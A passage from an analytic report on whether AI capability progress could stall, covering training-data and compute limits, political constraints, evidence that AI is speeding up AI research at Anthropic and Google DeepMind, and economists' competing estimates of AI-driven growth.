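More compute is less useful without more training data. Developers have usually increased model size and training data together. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so data has to grow with the square root of compute. If compute rises fivefold a year, data has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. The amount of text people write doesn't grow that fast, so developers who already use much of the internet will eventually run short.

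The Llama 3.1 models give some evidence of what would happen if developers had more compute but no more data. Meta trained the small, medium and large versions on the same body of text. The time horizon still rose with compute, but less steeply toward the largest model. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that the lack of extra data may be why, and their straight line fitted better once they corrected for it.

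Training on problems whose answers a computer can check eases the shortage, because a model generates its own training material by attempting them. But someone still has to create problems of the right difficulty, since a model learns little from those it always or never solves. As models improve, useful problems become longer, and each attempt takes more compute.

This approach works worst for jobs where success is hard to define, such as drawing up a business plan. Progress could therefore continue in mathematics and programming while slowing in much of the rest of the economy. A shortage of training tasks is one possible explanation for the weak results on METR's tests of judgment. This shortage is also much harder to measure than limits on chips or electricity.

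### Gains that may not repeat

Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from changes that companies can make only once. The usual example is reinforcement learning, which took up a small share of training compute when developers began to use it heavily for reasoning models. They could therefore increase it much faster than their total compute grew, by moving compute over from other kinds of training.

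The table gives an invented example in which total compute grows fourfold every year.

| | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| After 1 year | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40-fold |
| After 2 years | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 20-fold |
| After 3 years | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 4-fold |

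In the first two years, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows far faster than total compute. Once it reaches half the total, its share can at most double, and after that it can grow only as fast as total compute. If its rapid growth caused the faster progress, progress should slow to its earlier pace even if total compute keeps growing at the same rate. Models would keep the abilities they had gained. Some forecasters who accept this argument expected that in 2026 or 2027 time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months.

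A similar argument applies to the compute a model uses per answer. Letting a model work for an hour instead of a minute may help a lot, but it costs about 60 times as much. Another 60-fold increase would take 60 hours. Long answers also compete with other users' requests for chips. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the text that models process and produce appears to be growing much faster than supply.

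However, companies are also getting more out of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice the growth in raw computing power. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This lets companies use more computing power for each answer before the cost becomes prohibitive.

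The faster pace had not slowed by November 2026. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, about six points above the trend line for earlier reasoning models. At 14 points a year, that is roughly five months ahead of the trend. One score is limited evidence, though. The argument about reinforcement learning also gives no exact date for a slowdown, because the timing depends on how much of their compute companies already devote to the method, and they rarely publish that.

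Even if these gains fade, another method could take over. Reinforcement learning became important just as the gains from pre-training were disappointing many observers. A way for models to learn from experience on the job is an obvious candidate, because they are still poor at it. But no one can predict when such a discovery will come, so it is a weak basis for forecasting steady progress.

### Political limits

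Governments could slow AI progress even if companies had all the chips, power and money they wanted. The most immediate obstacle is opposition to data centers, which had enough voter support in the November 2026 midterm elections to worry investors. State and local governments can refuse permits or delay grid connections. Developers have been able to build elsewhere, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many places still compete for data centers with tax breaks. Local opposition would therefore have to become much more widespread before it had much effect on total construction.

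National limits would be harder to avoid. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. So an American limit would cover most of the compute available for training frontier models, and developers in other countries could not quickly make up the difference.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Regulators would need a reliable way to measure that growth, and an error of two or three points on the ECI equals about two months of progress. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it at the start of 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.

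## Could AI that does AI research outweigh those limits?

A company that can't get more chips can still look for ways to use the ones it has more efficiently, and AI models now do a growing share of that work. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, progress might continue even as compute growth slows. Anthropic seems to have sped up in roughly this way, and over the past year it probably improved its models about twice as fast as before. But its compute was also growing quickly during that time, so the speed-up is weak evidence that research done by AI could make up for a shortage of chips.

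### When the feedback can sustain itself

Suppose a developer doubles its software efficiency, so it needs half as much compute for the same result. If AI models do its research, it can now run twice as many of them on the same chips. Whether they find the next doubling sooner depends on how much harder that doubling is to find.

The growth equation behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts can express this exactly. In that equation, software efficiency (A) grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, with E standing for the compute used in experiments. Let E instead stand for all research effort, and suppose it rises in proportion to A because AI does the research. Then:

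growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, even with a fixed number of chips, but if λ is smaller, each takes longer and the acceleration fades. The ratio λ/β is how many times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort, so progress speeds up on its own only if the ratio exceeds one. The same condition matters in models of explosive economic growth.

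The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 12 months. In the top row, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4; in the middle row, both are 0.5; and in the bottom row, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
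| 0.67 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |

Research also needs compute for experiments, which makes the condition harder to meet. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labor alone then raises progress by only 46%. If the supply of chips were fixed, progress would keep speeding up only if each doubling of overall research effort produced more than 1.8 doublings of efficiency.

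AI that does AI research could still help a great deal even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings half a doubling of software efficiency, and the number of AIs doing research depends on both chips and software. Software efficiency would eventually grow twice as fast as it would without the feedback. But halving compute growth would still halve software progress, so the limits on chips would matter as much as before.

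### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that such feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, ending in late October. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

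The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, so it shows progress that outsiders would otherwise see months later or not at all. METR did not test these models itself. It dated each one by when most Anthropic employees got access to it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public part of its case relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

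| Analysis of benchmark scores | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty, for example, can move the estimate much further, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

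The figure is lower when METR includes other developers, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so some of its gain may have been catching up. Epoch AI's public scores support the catch-up explanation, since the best score across all developers rose at almost the same rate before and after August 2025, at least until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

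Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting change of pace, but the newer, unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Claude Fable 5.2's public score of 174, about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, is also consistent with a lasting acceleration.

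*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent stall, but not against the compute limits described above, because those would probably take longer than a year to slow the leading companies.

Outsiders can't check the finding on bottlenecks, either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including details of bottlenecks, forecasts for future models and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

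METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition, in which Anthropic publicly put its acceleration below a factor of two. Using the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic makes its judgment more credible, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

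### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's own figures can make the acceleration look much larger. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa examined what the figure implies for research. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, the researcher could at most double the number of projects they finish, by spending all eight hours on the other work.

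But a researcher in that position would also need only twice as much code, and Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much. Some of the extra code probably replaces other work, and some of it is probably worth little. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now they try far more ideas. More code can therefore replace some of the effort of choosing experiments.

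Kwa assumes that the two kinds of work can partly replace each other. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard formula from economics gives:

gain in researcher output = (gain in code)^0.5

Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, even if AI doesn't help with anything else. Kwa settles on about 2.5. Some colleagues at METR thought this relied too heavily on one measure, since AI tends to write longer code and people now generate code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR experiment, developers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI.

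The table shows the results of Kwa's formula under three assumptions about how much of the code is useful. The last column uses Greenblatt's equation and holds research compute at its previous level.

| Gain in useful code | Gain in researcher output | Gain in the pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

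Surveys of researchers don't settle the question. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is very unlikely to be right if it means that AI is as useful as everyone working four times as fast at everything. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

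Controlled experiments have also become difficult. METR (2026) began a new one in August 2025 to time developers with and without AI, but many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. If those developers gain the most from AI, the experiment will understate its benefits.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the company's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest.

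METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a company can also give its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. After counting the extra research compute, he finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace to less than 1.5 times what it was before.

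The difference matters for a stall because a shortage of chips would slow the acceleration if it needed more research compute.

If AI had caused the whole doubling, its effect on researchers would have to be large enough to make software improve more than twice as fast, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Training compute supplies part of the growth in capability, and its growth has not sped up, so software has to make up the difference. If compute and software used to contribute equally, software progress would have to triple.

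Research labor has to speed up more than software progress does because experiments also need compute. Cotra's simple model makes labor and experiment compute equally important, so tripling software progress through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. She raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain, about 12-fold, but they did so in informal emoji polls, and self-reports can be wrong. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

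More research compute makes METR's estimate easier to explain. In Greenblatt's equation, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labor if compute stays on its earlier trend, but only three times as much if research compute also rises to triple that trend. A threefold labor gain is much closer to Kwa's estimate and to what most users of AI report, which makes Tadepalli's explanation more plausible. Anthropic hasn't published the compute figures needed to test it.

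The extra compute may itself result from better models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. By his figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This feedback can ease a company's financial limits for a time, but it can't expand the world's chip supply nearly as fast.

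### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

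In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His remark is compatible with the October report. If new ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research effort each year to keep progress steady, and AI may now provide much of that effort. Still, the October report's index and counts of code changes are better evidence of how fast the lab is progressing than one executive's judgment.

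### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Gundlach and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, close to the usual figure. An accurate estimate would help show whether research effort raises efficiency enough to sustain the feedback. But Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. No one can yet say with confidence whether each doubling of research effort brings more or less than one doubling of efficiency.

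Researchers also disagree about what these estimates measure, because some methods may work much better in large models. If a method saves 10% of the compute in a small model but 90% in a very large one, measured efficiency will rise for years as companies train larger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. Epoch AI thinks a few such methods may explain much of the measured progress.

This would weaken the case that AI researchers could keep progress going on a fixed supply of chips, unless they found methods that depend less on scale. They could run many small experiments, but a method that helps only large models may show little benefit in a small one. Epoch AI suggests that better training data accounts for most software progress. AI can help write and check data, but doing this at scale also takes a lot of compute.

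### What each side expects in 2027

If the feedback is already strong, 2027 should bring much faster progress than 2026. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz cites a slower forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. In that forecast, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

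If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic should stay above its old pace only while its research compute keeps growing unusually fast. Respondents to METR's survey also expected fairly gradual gains, from AI making their work twice as valuable in March 2026 to 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. But cautious forecasts have recently been too low. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

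The ECI can roughly distinguish these futures. The trend line of 14 points a year reaches about 182 in November 2027. If Claude Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump and the frontier returns to its old pace, the best score should be about 188. If the frontier moves at twice the old pace, the best score should be about 202. A gap that large would be clear despite errors of two or three points, as long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks. Google's 88% figure should also fall quickly if AI is taking over the research.

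Even with a score of 202, we wouldn't know whether AI that does AI research can make up for a shortage of chips. Until chip production limits the leading labs, they will usually get better AI researchers and more research compute at the same time, so the effects of each will be hard to separate. A clearer test would be whether a lab's models keep improving at the same pace after its compute growth slows.

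## How much growth should AI bring if progress continues?

The cost of a stall depends on how much growth AI would otherwise have brought. Prominent estimates by economists range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to more than ten points. Estimates based on how people use AI today are mostly below one point. The larger ones assume that AI will take over much more work and that the tasks it can't do won't hold back the rest of the economy too much.

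### Counting tasks

The simplest method treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's complaint. The gain from AI is then:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

The economic gain from making a task cheaper is proportional to the task's share of total costs. If AI makes tasks that account for 10% of all costs 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. It works well for small savings but less well for large ones, because spending shifts between tasks when some become much cheaper.

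The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied this method in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks over ten years and cut their cost by 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of 0.66% after a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu explains in *Don't Believe the AI Hype* that he based the cost saving on studies of early chatbots, which tested ChatGPT in simple writing tasks and an AI assistant in customer service. These studies suggested that AI saved 27% of labor costs. The overall saving is smaller because labor makes up only about half the cost of these tasks. His estimate of 4.6% of tasks also dates from before AI agents could carry out long jobs on their own. The table shows what happens if either input was too low by half.

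| | Share of tasks | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Twice the share of tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| Twice the saving | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| Both doubled | 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.6% | 0.26 points |

Even doubling both inputs raises the gain to only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. To add a full percentage point a year, AI would have to cut costs by 30% on a third of all tasks.

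Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and used larger inputs to calculate a gain of 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The International Monetary Fund estimates a gain of 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, depending on how quickly AI spreads.

These figures are close to what many economists expected before the AI advances of 2026. In a 2025 poll described in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 46% of the American experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over the next ten years. 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought AI would more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth.

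### Anthropic's three scenarios

A single figure for the share of tasks combines what AI can do with how often people use it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's economics team. They describe three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 but don't say how likely each is.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
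|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 40% of the work in 30% of tasks, or 12% of the total. A 57% productivity gain is 0.45 in logarithms, the unit the model uses. Multiplying by labor's 60% share of income gives:

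0.12 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 3.2%

The full model produces nearly the same TFP gain, 3.1%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, because profitable uses of AI attract investment and the capital stock ends up 14% larger. Since capital's share of income is about 0.4, the extra capital accounts for roughly five percentage points of the GDP gain.

More than half of the benefit therefore depends on whether companies can build enough data centers and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply capital fairly readily. If supply responds less to higher returns, the GDP gain falls from 8.3% to 6.4% in the substantial scenario and from 32% to 21% in the extreme one. So a shortage of chips or credit could reduce growth even if models kept improving.

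The same arithmetic roughly shows what better models contribute. Suppose adoption reached 40%, as in the substantial scenario, but AI could do only what it does in the modest one. TFP would then rise by about 1.4%, less than half the increase in the substantial scenario.

In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of the affected work without a person, creates no new tasks for office and professional workers, and pushes overall unemployment to almost 12%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says this would probably require AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. Some economists who reviewed an early draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

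AI may already have delivered much of the gain that Acemoglu expected over a decade. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work. With productivity gains of 35% to 57%, TFP would already be 0.25–0.4% higher, an effect too small to detect reliably in national productivity figures. It is also too early to tell from those figures which of the three scenarios is closest to reality, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

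### Why some tasks hold back the rest

Larger forecasts depend on what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some tasks but not at others. Suppose making a product takes equal amounts of design and assembly, and output is:

output = 2 / (1/design + 1/assembly)

If design and assembly are both 1, output is 1. Doubling design raises output to 1.33, and increasing design tenfold raises it to 1.82. Even unlimited design raises it only to 2, the same as doubling both design and assembly. Assembly has become what economists call a weak link, a task that limits total output because other tasks can't replace it.

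Jones and Tonetti apply this idea to the whole economy. If machines can do tasks worth a share s of GDP in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes, then:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. The table shows how many times larger GDP would become.

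| Share of GDP that machines can produce without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (roughly half of all labor) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% larger if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which unlimited output in a third of the economy would raise GDP by about 19%. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below one to above one, an uncertainty that matters a great deal once AI can do most tasks.

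The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If AI took over a third of the economy and all the people and equipment it freed were just as productive in the remaining tasks, output from those tasks would rise by half. At a σ of 0.3, GDP would then rise by nearly 80% instead of 19%. Moving that many people into new occupations would take years, so the 19% figure is a better guide to the near term than to the long run.

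The history of computing supports the idea of weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Chad Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. But information technology's share of the American economy has stayed at a few percent because prices fell so fast. Average income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

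Jones also considers a gloomier explanation for that steady growth. Perhaps each great invention only kept growth from slowing, and AI is the next one the economy needs to keep growing at 2%. If so, a stall could push growth below its historical rate.

Jones and Tonetti's accounting gives this some support. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. The figure is uncertain because they measured past automation by querying ChatGPT. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

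Their model suggests that if automation continues at its historical pace, growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 will be 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as computers have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

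### Checking AI's work

Someone who uses AI to write a legal brief still has to check it. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, calls this the "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Unlike a spreadsheet, which does arithmetic reliably, a language model can produce a convincing mistake, so the people responsible for the result still need the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

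Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report. If AI drafts it in 5 minutes and the analyst checks it in 20, the analyst can finish more than twice as many reports in the same time. An instant draft would save only another 5 minutes. If checking takes an hour because the analyst has to reconstruct the whole argument, the report takes longer with AI than without it.

Frey expects AI to add less to productivity growth than computers did in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year. He compares a study in which AI raised customer-support productivity by about 14% with METR's early-2025 experiment, in which AI slowed programmers down.

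METR's result is weak evidence about current agents, which are much more capable than the tools METR studied. Frey's argument is stronger for work where errors are serious and hard to notice. More reliable models would need less checking, and courts or insurers could develop better ways to decide what needs checking. A capability stall would prevent most of the gains in reliability, but courts and insurers could still get better at deciding what to check.

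### How growth could explode

Growth can accelerate without limit in some models if machines do all the work, including research. Ordinarily, each additional machine adds less output than the last because there aren't enough workers to go with it. If machines can replace those workers, doubling the machines doubles output. The growth rate of capital is:

growth in capital = investment share × output / capital − depreciation

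Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 times its yearly output, and loses 5% of that capital each year to wear and obsolescence. Capital then grows by 3% a year. With full automation, output can grow at the same rate indefinitely, but 3% a year isn't explosive growth.

Automated research makes the growth rate climb. If new ideas make each machine twice as productive, capital grows by 11% a year with the same investment share. Doubling productivity again raises the rate to 27%. A richer economy can also pay for more research, which brings the next improvement sooner.

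In a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, automating 8% of tasks doubles the growth rate and automating 13% makes growth explosive. But World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cautions that these low thresholds depend on simplifying assumptions. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of one, which means no task is essential. In the model, automating computer-hardware research also has about ten times as much effect as automating ordinary production.

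In another model, described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, fast growth requires more automation. Growth may exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI does about 50–70% of them.

Tasks that are hard to automate can prevent runaway growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth can stay steady even when production is almost completely automated. Hard-to-automate tasks can also keep automated research from making growth run away, since a laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for cells to grow.

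Korinek worked on both the explosive model and Anthropic's scenarios, and the two treat research very differently. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030 because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, since the model behind it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

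### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Leading figures in AI often expect explosive growth soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. But the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is much more reasonable to expect, though they don't offer it as a forecast.

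An economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing by 2% becomes about 35% larger. At 16.6%, an economy becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Growth can't jump to its new rate overnight, so after a slow start, it would have to be even faster later for the economy to reach the same size by the same date.

Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion. They say it would happen in reality only if all of these assumptions held:

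- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, which makes technology advance explosively.

The assumption about spending matters because each industry affects GDP growth in proportion to its share of the economy. An automated industry that grows by 40% a year adds 8 percentage points to GDP growth if it makes up 20% of spending. If its prices fall so far that its share drops to 5%, it adds only 2 percentage points. People may then spend more on things that AI can't supply, such as land or the company of another person.

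Firms could also struggle to find buyers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Owners of capital receive nearly all the additional income, and they would have to spend or invest it for firms to keep expanding. Anthropic's model doesn't include the possibility that they won't.

The assumption about research may be stricter than necessary for a short boom. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any help from faster research, because AI takes over so many tasks at once. But that growth would fade once AI had taken over all the tasks it could do. Explosive research matters more for keeping growth above 10% for many years.

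Moll and Imas have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet doesn't fully test their claim about double-digit rates.

### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become for current investment to pay off, rather than guessing which tasks AI will take over.

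The five technology companies that do most of the spending invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of their equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, that spending could maintain a capital stock of $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, based on past spending, company forecasts and their own estimates. After allowing for replacements, they calculate how much larger the new capital stock would be:

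(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

In their model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity, so having 2.7 times as much capital makes sense only if each company's AI business becomes about 2.7 times as productive. This productivity gain applies only to the AI sector, which produced roughly 3% of output before the boom. If the sector's output grows to 2.7 times its old size, GDP ends up about 5% larger by 2030. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares the yearly effect to that of the 1990s technology boom.

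The 5% gain assumes no further breakthroughs. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another equally large productivity jump in 2029, and the same chance in 2030. One jump would raise the gain to about 20 percentage points by 2030, and two would raise it to 58. The 50% figure reflects ignorance about AI's future, so the resulting probabilities have little value as a forecast.

The estimate of 2.7 depends on companies being right about their own investments. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI could be a bubble, or that companies may be building for the same customers, whom only one of them can win. Much of the 2027 investment also hasn't happened yet. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the formula would give 2.4. But the model leaves out productivity gains at firms that use AI, which could be larger than those at firms that supply it.

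### How much a stall could prevent

The loss from a stall depends heavily on which forecast is right. If a stall turned Anthropic's substantial scenario into its modest one, American GDP in 2030 would be $34.1 trillion instead of $36.3 trillion at 2025 prices, a loss of $2.2 trillion, or about 6%. If the stall prevented the extreme scenario instead, the loss would be $10.3 trillion.

The potential loss grows over longer periods. Simulations by the research organization RAND suggest that annual growth from 2025 to 2045 would be 3.8 percentage points higher in an economy with autonomous AI agents than in one that limits AI to tools. Today's models already act as agents, so a stall now wouldn't eliminate all of that extra growth.

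| Forecast | Method | Figure | Does it need much better AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks × cost saving | 0.07 points a year | No |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same method, larger inputs | 0.7 points a year | Probably little |
| International Monetary Fund | Range of outcomes for adoption | 0.1–0.8 points a year | Adoption matters more |
| Frey | Cost of checking AI's work | Less than the computer age added | No, but reliability would help |
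| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Tasks × adoption × productivity gain | 0.4 points in 2030 | A little |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Same | 3.4 points in 2030 | Yes |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Same | 13.4 points in 2030 | Yes, probably self-improving AI |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further jumps | Productivity needed to justify investment | 5 points in total by 2030 | No, but current AI must pay off |
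| Wachter and Wachter, one or two jumps | Same | 20–58 points in total by 2030 | Yes |
| Moll and Imas | Plausible income level in 15 years | Total growth of 4–5% a year | Yes |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Simulation with weak links | Total growth of 13% by 2040 | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Simulation of automation | Total growth above 20% | Yes, AI must do about 30% of tasks |

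## Has AI raised American productivity yet?

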